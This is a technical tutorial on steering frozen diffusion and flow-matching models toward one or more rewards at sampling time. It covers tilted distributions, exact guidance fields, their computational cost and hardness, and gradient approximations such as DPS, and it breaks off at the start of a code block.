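# Steering pretrained generative models with several rewards at inference time: conflicts, text alignment and fidelity to the data

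## How a frozen generative model makes a sample, and what steering it means

In machine learning, a generative model is a neural network that produces new examples (images, sounds, molecules, robot trajectories) resembling its training data. Many of the best-known image and video generators are diffusion models or flow models, which turn random noise into a finished sample over a series of small steps. Training one takes a great deal of data and computing, and afterwards people often want samples with properties it wasn't trained to produce, such as pictures that human raters prefer or a protein that binds a particular target. One way to get them is inference-time steering, or guidance, which changes the sampling steps but not the model's weights. A model whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen model.

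Steering is harder with several goals at once. For example, someone editing a portrait may want it to match a new caption and keep the sitter's face. Steering strongly toward either goal, and especially toward both, can produce an image unlike anything the model would make unaided. Why this happens depends on how these models produce a sample.

### From noise to data

Flow matching is the easiest version to explain from nothing. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, reduce it to a recipe: choose a path from noise to data, then train a network to follow it. Every object is a list of d numbers; a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has d = 49,152. Draw a noise vector x₀ from a standard Gaussian, pick a training example x₁ at random, and join them with a straight line:

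xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, for t between 0 and 1

At t = 0, xₜ is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the training example. In between, it is a mix of the two, with less noise as t increases. As t increases, xₜ moves along a straight line at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. Each training step picks a random t, feeds xₜ and t to the network, and penalises the squared distance between the network's output v(xₜ, t) and x₁ − x₀.

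The penalty never reaches zero, because many different pairs of noise and data pass through the same point on their way to different places. Under squared error the best possible output is the average over all of them:

v(x, t) = E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ = x]

Each line ends at a real image, and Lipman and colleagues prove that following the average direction also leads to the data, for the whole population of points though not for each pair. Write pₜ for the distribution of the noisy points xₜ. If the noise vectors all move according to v, their distribution is pₜ at every time t, so at t = 1 it is the distribution of the data. This works because the averaged velocity carries the same net probability mass through every location as all the separate lines together. Individual points follow curved paths and end somewhere other than the images they were paired with in training.

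To make a sample, then, draw x₀ and take n steps of size h = 1/n with the Euler method:

xₜ₊ₕ = xₜ + h·v(xₜ, t)

The numerical error vanishes as the steps get smaller. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and Meta's Movie Gen Video among the systems built with this procedure.

### Diffusion models, and sampling with fresh noise

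Diffusion models, which came before flow matching, mix data with Gaussian noise on a different schedule, and their networks usually predict the noise or the clean example instead of a velocity. Gao, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2025) show in *Diffusion Models and Gaussian Flow Matching* that the two frameworks describe the same generative model when the starting noise is Gaussian, and that simple algebra converts one network's output into the other's.

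The conversion also yields the score, ∇ log pₜ(x), which is the direction in which the density of noisy points rises fastest. On the straight path it equals (t·v(x, t) − x)/(1 − t). With the score in hand, a sampler can add randomness along the way. The Euler steps above solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt. The stochastic version (SDE) is

dx = [v(x, t) + (σₜ²/2)·∇ log pₜ(x)] dt + σₜ dW

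where dW stands for fresh Gaussian noise at every instant. The noise spreads the points out, the score term draws them back towards denser regions, and for the crowd as a whole the effects cancel. Holderrieth and Erives prove that pₜ stays the same for any noise level σₜ ≥ 0, even one chosen after training. Setting σₜ = 0 recovers the ODE.

Under the ODE, the starting noise determines the sample, while under the SDE the same starting noise can lead to many different samples. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) adds that numerical error shows up differently in the two. The claim that both produce the same distribution also assumes a perfect network and infinitely small steps. With a real network, some noise levels work better than others, and people find the best one by trial and error. *Benchmarking Generative Models for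 Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) warns that the division by 1 − t in the score magnifies errors in the velocity near the end of sampling and makes samples bunch together too tightly.

### The predicted endpoint

A reward scores finished samples, and halfway through sampling there is no finished sample to score. Most steering methods therefore need a forecast. On the straight line the remaining distance x₁ − xₜ equals (1 − t)(x₁ − x₀), and averaging both sides over every pair that passes through xₜ gives the predicted endpoint:

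x̂₁ = E[x₁ | xₜ] = xₜ + (1 − t)·v(xₜ, t)

Computing this point takes one evaluation of the network. A single Euler step from t to 1 would land on the same point, as Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*.

Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common, and a noisy point is at 0.2 when t = 0.5. The point could have come from either number, and Bayes' rule gives +1 a probability of 0.69, so the average endpoint is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The velocity at that point is 0.36, so the formula gives the same endpoint, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.38.

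But the predicted endpoint, 0.38, is not in the data. If the ODE continues from 0.2, it ends at +1, because no path crosses zero in this symmetric example. The predicted endpoint is an average over all the data points that a noisy point might have come from, and early on that average may not resemble any finished sample. With images, it is a blur. The problem fades as t increases. At t = 0.9, a point near 0.9 has a predicted endpoint of 1 to many decimal places.

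### What steering aims at

A reward r(x) gives each finished sample a number, with higher being better. It might be a classifier's log-probability that a picture shows a dog, or a network's estimate of how much people will like the picture. Several rewards are usually added to give r = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G, as in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A gain on one reward can then make up for an equal loss on another. In drug design, one of the examples in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the goals include strong binding and low toxicity, which often conflict.

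The standard target is the tilted distribution. Take the model's own distribution p, multiply it by the exponential of the reward, and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)) / Z

Suppose 90% of a model's landscapes show daytime and 10% show night, and the reward is 0 for day and 2 for night. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so after tilting about 45% of landscapes show night. If the reward for night is 6 instead, the share is about 98%. An image that the model never produces still has probability zero after tilting, however high its reward.

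The exponential looks arbitrary, but it is the exact solution to a natural problem. Let KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measure how far a distribution q has moved from the model's distribution p. Now look for the q that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − KL(q‖p)

which is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the model. By the definition of p*, r(x) = log p*(x) − log p(x) + log Z. Substituting this turns the objective into log Z − KL(q‖p*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at q = p*. Uehara and colleagues put a factor α in front of the penalty, which has the same effect as dividing the reward by α.

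For the landscapes, with the reward for night at 2, the numbers come out like this:

| Share of night scenes | Expected reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the model unsteered) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% (tilted) | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 100% (highest reward) | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

By this measure, maximising the reward alone is worse than not steering at all. The aim already includes fidelity, so exact sampling from the tilted distribution needs no further safeguard to stay close to the model, with whatever faults it has. The target remains well defined when rewards conflict. If no sample satisfies both, the tilted distribution favours compromises that the model can plausibly produce. But sampling from it exactly is difficult. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, find that the usual approximations overshoot, increasing the reward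 but losing fidelity even when the data follow a simple Gaussian distribution.

### The data manifold, and where the velocity goes wrong

Almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static. Realistic images fill a thin region of the space of possible grids. Researchers call this region the data manifold, after the geometric term for a smooth surface, and describe guided samples that leave it as "off-manifold".

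"On the manifold" is better understood as "where the model's distribution has appreciable density" than as "on a literal surface", so drift is a matter of degree. A surface has no thickness, so nearly every point is off it and there is no room for being slightly off. A surface also doesn't match what these models do. Holderrieth and Erives point out that the flow of a neural velocity field is invertible, so each point of the space comes from exactly one starting noise. Gaussian noise has some density everywhere, so the model's output does too, even at images of static. The density becomes extremely small in some regions but never reaches zero.

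The point with the highest probability density can be untypical of a model's samples. A standard Gaussian in 49,152 dimensions has its highest density at the all-zero vector, yet almost every draw has a length near √49,152, or about 222. Something similar happens with images. In *D-Flow*, Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) blanked out a square in the middle of a test photograph and found that their model gave the damaged version a higher likelihood than the original (1.84 bits per dimension against 2.02, where lower means more likely). A high likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee that an image looks real, which depends instead on whether the image falls where samples usually fall.

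Thin regions matter to steering because the training loss averages only over points drawn from pₜ. Errors where pₜ is close to zero add almost nothing to the loss, so training doesn't correct them. In the two-number example at t = 0.9, the training points cluster around −0.9 and +0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Zero is nine standard deviations from the center of either cluster, so no training run will draw a point there and the network has to extrapolate. The correct velocity also changes fastest near zero, going from about −9.5 at x = −0.05 to about +9.5 at x = +0.05.

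Unsteered sampling rarely reaches such regions. A guidance term can push a point into one, and the next step then uses an inaccurate velocity, which may move the point further off course. Yu and colleagues call this off-manifold drift and attribute it to low-density regions where the pretrained field is poorly calibrated. The region where points should lie also changes with t. At t = 0.5, every training point is half noise, so a clean photograph falls outside that region.

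### Two other ways to get higher rewards

Steering changes only the velocity, replacing v with v + g, where g(x, t) is a guidance field computed from the reward. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it can have the same aim, since Uehara and colleagues show that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning targets the same tilted distribution. Fine-tuning needs a training run for each new reward but adds no computation to sampling afterward, while steering can use a new reward immediately but adds computation to every sample. The two can be combined, and steered samples can also serve as training data for later fine-tuning.

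Optimising the starting noise also leaves the weights unchanged, and is easier to mistake for steering. In D-Flow, Ben-Hamu and colleagues draw x₀, run the ODE to the end, and score the result. They then differentiate the score back through every solver step, use the gradient to adjust x₀, and repeat the process. This typically takes 5 to 15 minutes per sample, and 30 to 40 for large text-to-image models. *Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning* (2026) attributes the long running time to differentiating through the entire trajectory, whereas ordinary gradient guidance needs one backward pass through the network at each step.

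The extra computation helps keep samples close to the data. Ben-Hamu and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly trained model, optimizing the reward through x₀ filters its gradient, keeping mostly the directions in which the data vary. In one demonstration, they reconstructed a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, from 90% of its pixels, and the intermediate images showed other species of bulbul instead of degrading into noise.

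Still, this is a search for the highest reward, with no KL penalty unless someone adds a substitute. Because every point has a starting noise that leads to it, a search that runs long enough can in principle reach any image, realistic or not. In the landscape example, a successful search returns a night scene every time, as in the bottom row of the table. Feng and colleagues also distinguish reweighting a distribution from optimising through the sampler, which is what D-Flow and the earlier FlowGrad do. Each search also yields only one sample, so *Dflow-SUR* (2025), which adapts D-Flow to aerodynamic design, needs separate runs from different starting noises to get a variety of shapes. The mix of shapes depends on where the runs began and where the optimiser stopped, and nothing makes it match the tilted probabilities.

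## The exact guidance field

Sampling with the correct tilted probabilities requires a guidance field g(x, t) that carries the starting noise to p* instead of p. An exact field exists and can be derived by the same averaging that gives a flow model its velocity.

### Reweighting the endpoints

The model's velocity at a noisy point x is the average of x₁ − x₀ over all the pairs of noise and data whose lines pass through x. Suppose someone trained a second model on data from the tilted distribution. Its training would use the same lines in different proportions, with each line to x₁ turning up more or less often according to exp(r(x₁)). The second model's velocity is therefore a reweighted average of the same x₁ − x₀, and g is the difference between the two averages. Feng and colleagues prove that adding this field to v produces the tilted distribution. On the straight path it is

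g(x, t) = E[ (P·exp(r(x₁))/Zₜ(x) − 1)·(x₁ − x₀) | xₜ = x ]

Zₜ(x) = E[ P·exp(r(x₁)) | xₜ = x ]

Both expectations are over the pairs that could have produced x, weighted by their probability under the original model. The factor exp(r(x₁)) gives more weight to lines whose endpoints have high reward. Dividing by Zₜ(x), the average weight at x, makes the new weights average to one. The −1 subtracts the original velocity, which the sampler already includes as v. The coupling ratio P corrects for how noise and data were paired in training, and it equals 1 when they were paired independently, as is standard.

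If every endpoint that x could still reach has the same reward, the bracket is zero and there is no push, however high that reward is. With P = 1 the formula also has a simpler form. A line through x has velocity (x₁ − x)/(1 − t), so

g(x, t) = (x̃₁ − x̂₁)/(1 − t), where x̃₁ = E[exp(r(x₁))·x₁ | xₜ = x]/Zₜ(x)

Here x̂₁ is the predicted endpoint and x̃₁ is the same average after reweighting. The field redirects the sampler from x̂₁ to x̃₁ in the remaining time.

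In the two-number example, at the noisy point 0.2 when t = 0.5, the endpoints −1 and +1 have probabilities 0.31 and 0.69. If −1 has a reward of 2 and +1 a reward of 0, multiplying the first probability by e² ≈ 7.39 and renormalising gives 0.77 and 0.23. The average endpoint moves from 0.380 to −0.537, so g = −0.917/0.5 = −1.83. This changes the velocity from the model's 0.36 to −1.47, which reverses the point's direction.

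Feng and colleagues note that infinitely many fields end at p*. The exact guidance field is the one that keeps the original mixing of data and noise. At every time t, the density of guided points is proportional to pₜ(x)·Zₜ(x), so in the example no region ever holds more than 1.8 times as many guided points as unguided ones. Exact guidance with a moderate reward therefore can't cause much off-manifold drift. Serious drift has to come from approximations, network errors, or a reward so extreme that the tilted distribution itself lies where the model's samples are rare.

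### Pairing and the coupling ratio

P is the ratio π′(x₀ | x₁)/π(x₀ | x₁), where π and π′ describe how the original and tilted models pair a data point with noise. If training draws noise and data independently, the noise has the same distribution for every data point, both before and after tilting, so P = 1.

Some developers instead pair noise with data by optimal transport, which minimizes the total squared distance between paired points. In the two-number example, exact optimal transport sends all negative noise to −1 and all positive noise to +1. After tilting, 88% of samples should be −1, but only half of the noise is negative, so some positive noise must be paired with −1. The original pairing gave those pairs zero density, so P is infinite for them.

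Under exact optimal transport, setting P = 1 anyway makes the guidance g zero everywhere. The lines never cross, so each noisy point has a single endpoint, and reweighting an average over one endpoint changes nothing. Feng and colleagues leave this case to future work, but argue that P stays close to 1 when noise and data are matched only within small random batches, because in a high-dimensional space this barely constrains which noise goes with which image.

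### The gradient of the value function

For Gaussian noise and independent pairing, the field is also a gradient. The relevant function is the value function

V(x, t) = log Zₜ(x) = log E[exp(r(x₁)) | xₜ = x]

which Uehara and colleagues describe as a look-ahead from a noisy state to the final reward. It is higher than the expected reward, because the exponential gives the best endpoints extra weight. At the point 0.2 in the example, the expected reward is 0.62 and V is 1.09.

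Given its endpoint x₁, a noisy point has a Gaussian distribution with mean t·x₁ and standard deviation 1 − t. The gradient of that log-density with respect to x is (t·x₁ − x)/(1 − t)². Differentiating V gives the reweighted average of this expression minus its ordinary average. The terms in x cancel, leaving

∇V(x, t) = t·(x̃₁ − x̂₁)/(1 − t)²

and comparing this with the formula for g gives

g(x, t) = ((1 − t)/t)·∇V(x, t)

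The gradient is with respect to the noisy point. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, since averaging over Gaussian noise smooths even a yes-or-no test. The factor (1 − t)/t grows without limit as t approaches 0, and Feng and colleagues warn that this makes guidance unstable near t = 0. The exact gradient shrinks in proportion to t, so the product stays finite, but a gradient estimate whose error doesn't also shrink will make the guidance far off in the first steps.

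### A Gaussian example

Let the data be single numbers from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance w, and let the reward be r(x) = −λ(x − a)², which pulls samples towards a target a with strength λ. Multiplying the two exponentials gives another Gaussian:

tilted mean = (μ + 2λw·a)/(1 + 2λw)

tilted variance = w/(1 + 2λw)

For μ = 0, w = 1, a = 3 and λ = 1, the tilted mean is 2 and the tilted variance is 1/3. The mean is below the target of 3 because the pretrained model rarely produces values near 3.

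Given a noisy point x, the endpoint is Gaussian too. Writing wₜ = (1 − t)² + t²w for the variance of the noisy points, its mean and variance are

m = μ + t·w·(x − tμ)/wₜ

s² = (1 − t)²·w/wₜ

Averaging exp(r) over this distribution gives the value function, and then its slope:

V = −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λs²) − ½·log(1 + 2λs²)

∂V/∂m = −2λ(m − a)/(1 + 2λs²)

Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the same result in any number of dimensions. The gradient with respect to x has the extra factor ∂m/∂x = t·w/wₜ, and multiplying by (1 − t)/t gives g.

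The numerator is the slope of the reward at the predicted endpoint m. The denominator weakens it while the endpoint is uncertain, since with a wide spread of possible endpoints some already lie near the target. With the numbers above and a noisy point whose predicted endpoint is 0:

| t | s² | Slope of the reward at m | Slope of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 6 | 5.86 |

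At t = 0, g is 2 at every starting point, which is the distance from the old mean to the tilted one. A method that used the reward's slope without the denominator would start with guidance three times too large.

### Doob's h-transform and the memoryless schedule

The same field comes out of an older result in probability theory, Doob's h-transform, which applies to samplers that add fresh noise. Let h(x, t) = E[exp(r(X₁)) | Xₜ = x], where X₁ is the place where the unguided stochastic sampler would end if it continued from x. The transform adds σₜ²·∇log h to the drift:

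dX = [v + (σₜ²/2)·∇log pₜ + σₜ²·∇log h] dt + σₜ dW

This multiplies the probability of each path by exp(r(X₁))/h(X₀, 0). The numerator is the tilt, and the denominator appears because guidance can't change the distribution of the starting noise. If X₀ and X₁ are independent, the denominator is the same for every path and only normalizes the distribution. Otherwise the final distribution is wrong. In the extreme case σₜ = 0, X₀ determines X₁, so the numerator and denominator cancel and the guided sampler behaves exactly like the unguided one.

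Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the memoryless schedule, σₜ² = 2(1 − t)/t, makes a sample's end point independent of its starting point. It does this by adding a large amount of noise early on. Under this schedule, log h equals V, and the equivalent ODE has the guidance term (σₜ²/2)·∇V = ((1 − t)/t)·∇V, which agrees with Feng and colleagues.

But the memoryless noise level is infinite at t = 0, so practitioners usually choose a finite one. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the resulting error for Gaussian data. In the example above, if the starting noise accounts for half of the endpoint's variance, the guided samples have mean 1.5 and variance 0.375 instead of 2 and 0.333. The samples are too close to those of the unsteered model, which is an error in the opposite direction from reward hacking.

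Reducing the noise doesn't have to cause this bias. The guided density is pₜ·exp(V) up to a constant, so its score is ∇log pₜ + ∇V, and the earlier result that any noise level preserves pₜ also applies to the guided model. The guidance term then becomes ((1 − t)/t + σₜ²/2)·∇V for any σₜ. However, V must be computed from the endpoints that training would have paired with x, which are no longer the endpoints the sampler would reach.

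### Why the field is expensive

For most models and rewards, V has no formula, so the sampler has to estimate it numerically, as Takakura, Wachi and colleagues point out in *Steepest Guidance* (2026). The most direct way is to draw many possible endpoints for the current noisy point, average exp(r) over them, take the logarithm, differentiate, and repeat this at every step. With 50 steps and 100 endpoints per step, this takes roughly 125,000 network evaluations instead of 50, because each endpoint requires running the sampler from the current point to the end.

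Even 100 endpoints may be far too few. Suppose one endpoint in a thousand has a reward of 10 and the rest have 0. The average of exp(r) is about 23, almost all of it from the rare endpoint, so V is about 3.1. Ten random endpoints will miss the rare one 99 times out of 100, and the estimate of V will then be 0 and provide no guidance. Taking the logarithm also biases the estimate when there are few samples, and Dandapanthula and Boffi trace reward hacking to this bias. Takakura and colleagues avoid the logarithm by following the gradient of the expected reward, which a few samples can estimate without bias, but this gradient differs from the exact guidance field.

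### When exact tilting is intractable

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that no efficient steering algorithm works for some very simple rewards, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time (NP ⊆ BPP), which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even when the algorithm has exact scores at every noise level, so a more accurate model would not remove the difficulty.

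The hard reward is −c·(w·x)², a penalty on a single weighted sum of the coordinates. The proof uses it to encode the partition problem, which asks whether a list of d whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Let w be the list, and let the model's distribution be uniform over all vectors of +1s and −1s, each of which assigns the numbers to two groups. A balanced split has w·x = 0 and no penalty. For every other split, |w·x| is at least 1, so with c = d + 5 its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2ᵈ such splits, so their total weight is small. If a balanced split exists, at least 200/201 of the tilted distribution lies on balanced splits, and a single sample would almost certainly reveal one.

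This worst-case result rules out an algorithm that works for every bounded distribution, but it doesn't show that tilting any particular image model is hard. The Gaussian example, for example, has the same kind of reward and a closed-form solution. The numbers in the list may also be exponentially large, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with their size, though Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. Still, penalties of this form are common. For instance, reconstructing an image from noisy linear measurements uses the reward −‖Mx − y‖²/(2σ²), where y is the measurement and M is the process that produced it.

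Linear rewards, r(x) = b·x, are easy. Moitra and colleagues show that tilting by one amounts to querying the same network at a shifted point. On the straight path, the reweighted endpoint at x equals the ordinary predicted endpoint at

x + ((1 − t)²/t)·b

so the sampler queries the network there instead of at x, and exact guidance needs no more evaluations than unguided sampling. The two-number example is such a case, because a straight line fits any two rewards. Here b = −1, the shifted point is −0.3, and the predicted endpoint there is −0.537, the same as before. With a trained network, though, the shift can be very large early on and may land where the network has seen little data. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of network errors open, noting that errors which are small on average for unguided samples may not be small along guided paths.

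Positive quadratic rewards, which grow with the square of one or a few weighted sums, can be rewritten as mixtures of linear tilts, which a sampler can draw from in turn. With many such sums the problem becomes hard again, even for algorithms whose running time may grow with the size of the entries. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the easy case to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on only k directions. Its algorithm samples from a mixture of linear tilts built on a coarse upper bound for the reward, then corrects for the overestimate by rejecting some samples, possibly most of them. The number of tilts in the mixture can grow as (1 + 4LR)ᵏ, where L bounds the reward's slope and R the range of the data in those directions. If LR = 10, that is about 69,000 tilts for three directions and more than 10¹⁶ for ten.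 Convex rewards favour extremes, so this result doesn't cover rewards for being close to a target, which are concave and are among the hard cases.

The same work shows that part of the difficulty comes from measuring closeness to the model by KL divergence. If the penalty is instead the squared distance that each sample moves, concave rewards become tractable, because one can draw a sample and then shift it to the best trade-off between reward and distance. But the result can look less like the data. In its example, the model's samples cluster around −2 and +2, and the reward is highest at +2. KL tilting shifts probability to the right-hand cluster. The distance penalty moves the left-hand cluster to 0, between the clusters, where the model produces almost no samples.

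### Monte Carlo guidance

Feng and colleagues propose estimating the two averages in the formula from samples that already exist. Draw N endpoints from the training data or the unguided model, without regard to the current noisy point. Give each a weight for how well it explains x, which for Gaussian noise is

ωᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − t·x₁⁽ⁱ⁾‖²/(2(1 − t)²))

The weighted average of the endpoints estimates x̂₁, and the average with weights ωᵢ·exp(r(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾)) estimates x̃₁. The method requires no training or reward gradient, and a more general version works for non-Gaussian noise. The estimate approaches the exact field as N grows. When Feng and colleagues raised N from 5 to 10,000 on two-dimensional test distributions, the error fell to about the level of the unguided model's.

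In high dimensions the weights become extremely uneven. Suppose that at t = 0.5 two candidate images with 49,152 values each fit x almost equally well, with average squared mismatches of 0.30 and 0.31 per value. Over the whole image the gap adds up to about 490, and the better candidate gets e⁹⁸³ times the weight of the other. One sample then dominates the average whatever N is, and the estimate depends on which images were drawn. Feng and colleagues recommend the method for fairly low-dimensional data and gently varying rewards. It did well in their robot-planning tests and badly at restoring photographs of faces, where they say an accurate estimate would take an infeasible number of samples.

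### Training a guidance network

The other direct route is to learn the field in advance. Guidance matching, also from Feng and colleagues, relies, as flow matching does, on squared error making the average the best prediction. Draw noise and data, mix them to get xₜ, and train one network to predict exp(r(x₁)) from xₜ. Its best possible output is Zₜ(xₜ). Train a second network to predict

(exp(r(x₁))/Zₜ(xₜ) − 1)·(x₁ − x₀)

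with the first network's output in place of Zₜ, and its best possible output is g. Nobody has to sample the endpoints of a given noisy point, because each training pair supplies one. Afterwards the sampler needs only one extra network evaluation per step and no calls to the reward.

For Gaussian noise, the first network is enough because g follows from the gradient of log Zₜ. Contrastive energy prediction, which Lu and colleagues introduced for diffusion models in 2023, learns this quantity by comparing samples instead of predicting exp(r) directly. Comparisons are sufficient because the gradient depends only on differences in V. The method is exact only under the Gaussian assumptions. When Feng and colleagues tested it on two-dimensional flows that started from non-Gaussian noise, it produced badly distorted distributions, while Monte Carlo guidance and guidance matching came close to the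 correct ones.

During training, a few rare examples can dominate the loss, because the target is about 22,000 for a reward of 10 but only 1 for a reward of 0. Feng and colleagues also say that training two networks jointly is unstable, and they blame this for weak results in their planning tests. They derive another loss that has the same ideal solution but doesn't require Zₜ. It weights the ordinary flow-matching loss by exp(r(x₁)).

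Every new reward requires data or model samples, scores for all of them, and another training run, which removes much of the convenience of steering a frozen model. Learning a separate field for each reward and adding the fields doesn't help much either. The value function of r₁ + r₂ is log E[exp(r₁)·exp(r₂) | xₜ], which equals the sum of the two rewards' value functions only if exp(r₁) and exp(r₂) are uncorrelated among the endpoints that xₜ can still reach. When endpoints that score well on one reward tend to score badly on the other, the sum is too high.

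## Approximate guidance from the gradient at the predicted endpoint

Most steering methods approximate the exact field by evaluating the reward at a single point, the predicted endpoint x̂₁, and pushing the sample in a direction that would raise the reward. This takes one network call per step, whereas averaging over simulated endpoints can take thousands. Feng and colleagues derive this approximation from the exact formula, which shows what it leaves out.

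### From the exact field to a gradient

With the coupling ratio P set to 1, the exact field is the average of (exp(r(x₁))/Zₜ(x) − 1)·(x₁ − x₀) over the pairs that pass through x. Now assume that the endpoints x can still reach lie close to their average, x̂₁. The average of exp(r) over those endpoints is then roughly its value at the average endpoint:

Zₜ(x) ≈ exp(r(x̂₁))

For the same reason, a first-order expansion around x̂₁ can stand in for the exponential at each endpoint:

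exp(r(x₁)) ≈ exp(r(x̂₁))·(1 + ∇r(x̂₁)·(x₁ − x̂₁))

Dividing one by the other and subtracting 1 leaves ∇r(x̂₁)·(x₁ − x̂₁). An endpoint gains weight if it lies uphill from the average and loses weight if it lies downhill. On the straight path x₁ − x₀ equals (x₁ − x)/(1 − t), so averaging the product gives

g(x, t) ≈ (1/(1 − t))·Σ·∇r(x̂₁)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the endpoints that x can still reach. The guidance is a schedule times the endpoint covariance times the reward gradient.

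In the two-number example, at the point 0.2 when t = 0.5, the endpoints −1 and +1 have an average of 0.38 and a variance of 1 − 0.38² = 0.856. A linear reward that equals 2 at −1 and 0 at +1 has slope −1, so the approximation gives −0.856/0.5 = −1.71, compared with the exact value of −1.83.

But the exact guidance depends only on the reward at −1 and +1, while the approximate guidance depends on the reward's slope at 0.38, where there are no data. Suppose the reward is a yes-or-no test that gives 2 below zero and 0 above it. The exact guidance is still −1.83, but the slope at 0.38 is zero, so the approximate guidance is zero too.

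### How the covariance filters the gradient

Suppose a half-finished portrait has a settled background, and the endpoints differ only in the sitter's expression. The endpoints have zero variance in the directions that change the background, so multiplying the reward gradient by their covariance Σ removes those parts and keeps the parts that change the expression. In general, Σ scales the gradient along each principal direction of Σ by the variance of the endpoints in that direction.

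A neural reward model's gradient often includes faint pixel patterns that raise the score without improving the picture. Plausible endpoints hardly vary in those directions, so Σ suppresses them, while a method that drops Σ leaves them in.

The protection is only partial. A covariance matrix describes a flat region, but real endpoints may lie on a curve or in separate clusters. If they lie on a ring, for instance, Σ allows guidance in every direction within the ring's plane, including toward the empty middle. Σ also doesn't limit how far the guidance pushes in the directions it allows.

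### Three treatments of the covariance

For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, Σ has about 2.4 billion entries (49,152²), so nobody computes it in full. Feng and colleagues describe three alternatives.

The simplest, cov-A, replaces Σ and the schedule with a number chosen by hand:

g = λₜ·∇r(x̂₁)

They recommend shrinking λₜ as t approaches 1, because the endpoints become more certain. The gradient is with respect to the predicted endpoint, so it can be computed without differentiating through the generative model. However, this guidance gives every direction the same weight, whether or not the endpoints vary in it.

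Another option, cov-L, trains a second network to predict Σ. Because Σ is an average over endpoints, the network can learn it by minimizing squared error, as in flow matching. Σ doesn't depend on the reward, so one trained network would work for every reward. The size of the matrix is an obvious obstacle for images, and Feng and colleagues leave cov-L out of their planning and image experiments.

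The most widely used option, cov-G, gets Σ from the generative model itself. When x moves slightly, the probability of each endpoint changes according to the slope of its log-density, (t·x₁ − x)/(1 − t)². The average endpoint therefore moves by the covariance between x₁ and that slope, which is

∂x̂₁/∂x = (t/(1 − t)²)·Σ

If a small change in the noisy point would change the predicted endpoint a lot, the endpoint is still uncertain in that direction. Substituting for Σ and applying the chain rule gives

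g(x, t) = ((1 − t)/t)·∇ₓ r(x̂₁(x))

This is the exact formula with the reward of the average endpoint in place of the value function V. Automatic differentiation computes it in one backward pass through the reward model and the generative model, without forming the matrix.

The argument requires Gaussian noise paired independently with the data. For models trained with other pairings, the derivation supports cov-A if P is close to 1, but it does not support cov-G. A trained network's derivative also only approximates the true covariance. Even so, cov-G beat cov-A by an average of 8 points in Feng and colleagues' robot-planning tests, where an expert scores 100.

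### DPS and its relatives

These methods are older than the derivation. In 2023, Chung and colleagues published diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which reconstructs images from incomplete or noisy measurements. It computes how well the predicted endpoint explains the measurement and differentiates the result with respect to the noisy point, as in cov-G. They justified it by starting from log E[exp(r(x₁)) | xₜ] and moving the expectation inside the exponential. They bounded the error this causes in E[exp(r)], but Feng and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't cover the error in the gradient of the logarithm, which guidance uses.

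Loss-guided diffusion (LGD), also from 2023, extends the idea from measurements to general losses. Its simplest version gives the same gradient as DPS. A fuller version draws several endpoints from a Gaussian around x̂₁ and averages exp(r) over them before taking the logarithm. This accounts for some of the uncertainty that DPS ignores.

Pseudoinverse-guided diffusion (ΠGDM), from the same year, handles that uncertainty by algebra for linear measurements. For the reward −‖Mx − y‖²/(2σ²), DPS uses the gradient Mᵀ(y − Mx̂₁)/σ². ΠGDM treats the endpoints as Gaussian around x̂₁ with variance s² and replaces that gradient with

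Mᵀ·(σ²I + s²MMᵀ)⁻¹·(y − Mx̂₁)

The extra term s²MMᵀ weakens the guidance while the endpoint is uncertain. In the Gaussian example with reward −λ(x − a)², the ΠGDM guidance is exactly the slope of V, which corrects guidance that would otherwise start three times too large. In that example s² is known, but for real images the user has to choose it.

Two other related methods differ mainly in how they use computation. FreeDoM (2023) uses the DPS gradient but repeats the guided step several times at some noise levels. FlowChef (2025) replaces the derivative of the predicted endpoint with the identity matrix, which makes it a form of cov-A.

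| Method | Treatment of the endpoint covariance | Backward pass through the generative model |
|---|---|---|
| DPS, one-sample LGD | Derivative of the predicted endpoint (cov-G) | Yes |
| FreeDoM | The same, with repeated steps | Yes |
| ΠGDM | The same, plus a hand-set spread s² that weakens the gradient | Yes |
| FlowChef | Hand-set scalar (cov-A) | No |

### One guided step and its cost

Large image models usually generate a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder network turns into pixels. Reward models score pixels, so each guided step has to run the decoder too. With cov-G, a step of size h looks like this, where w is the guidance strength:

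```
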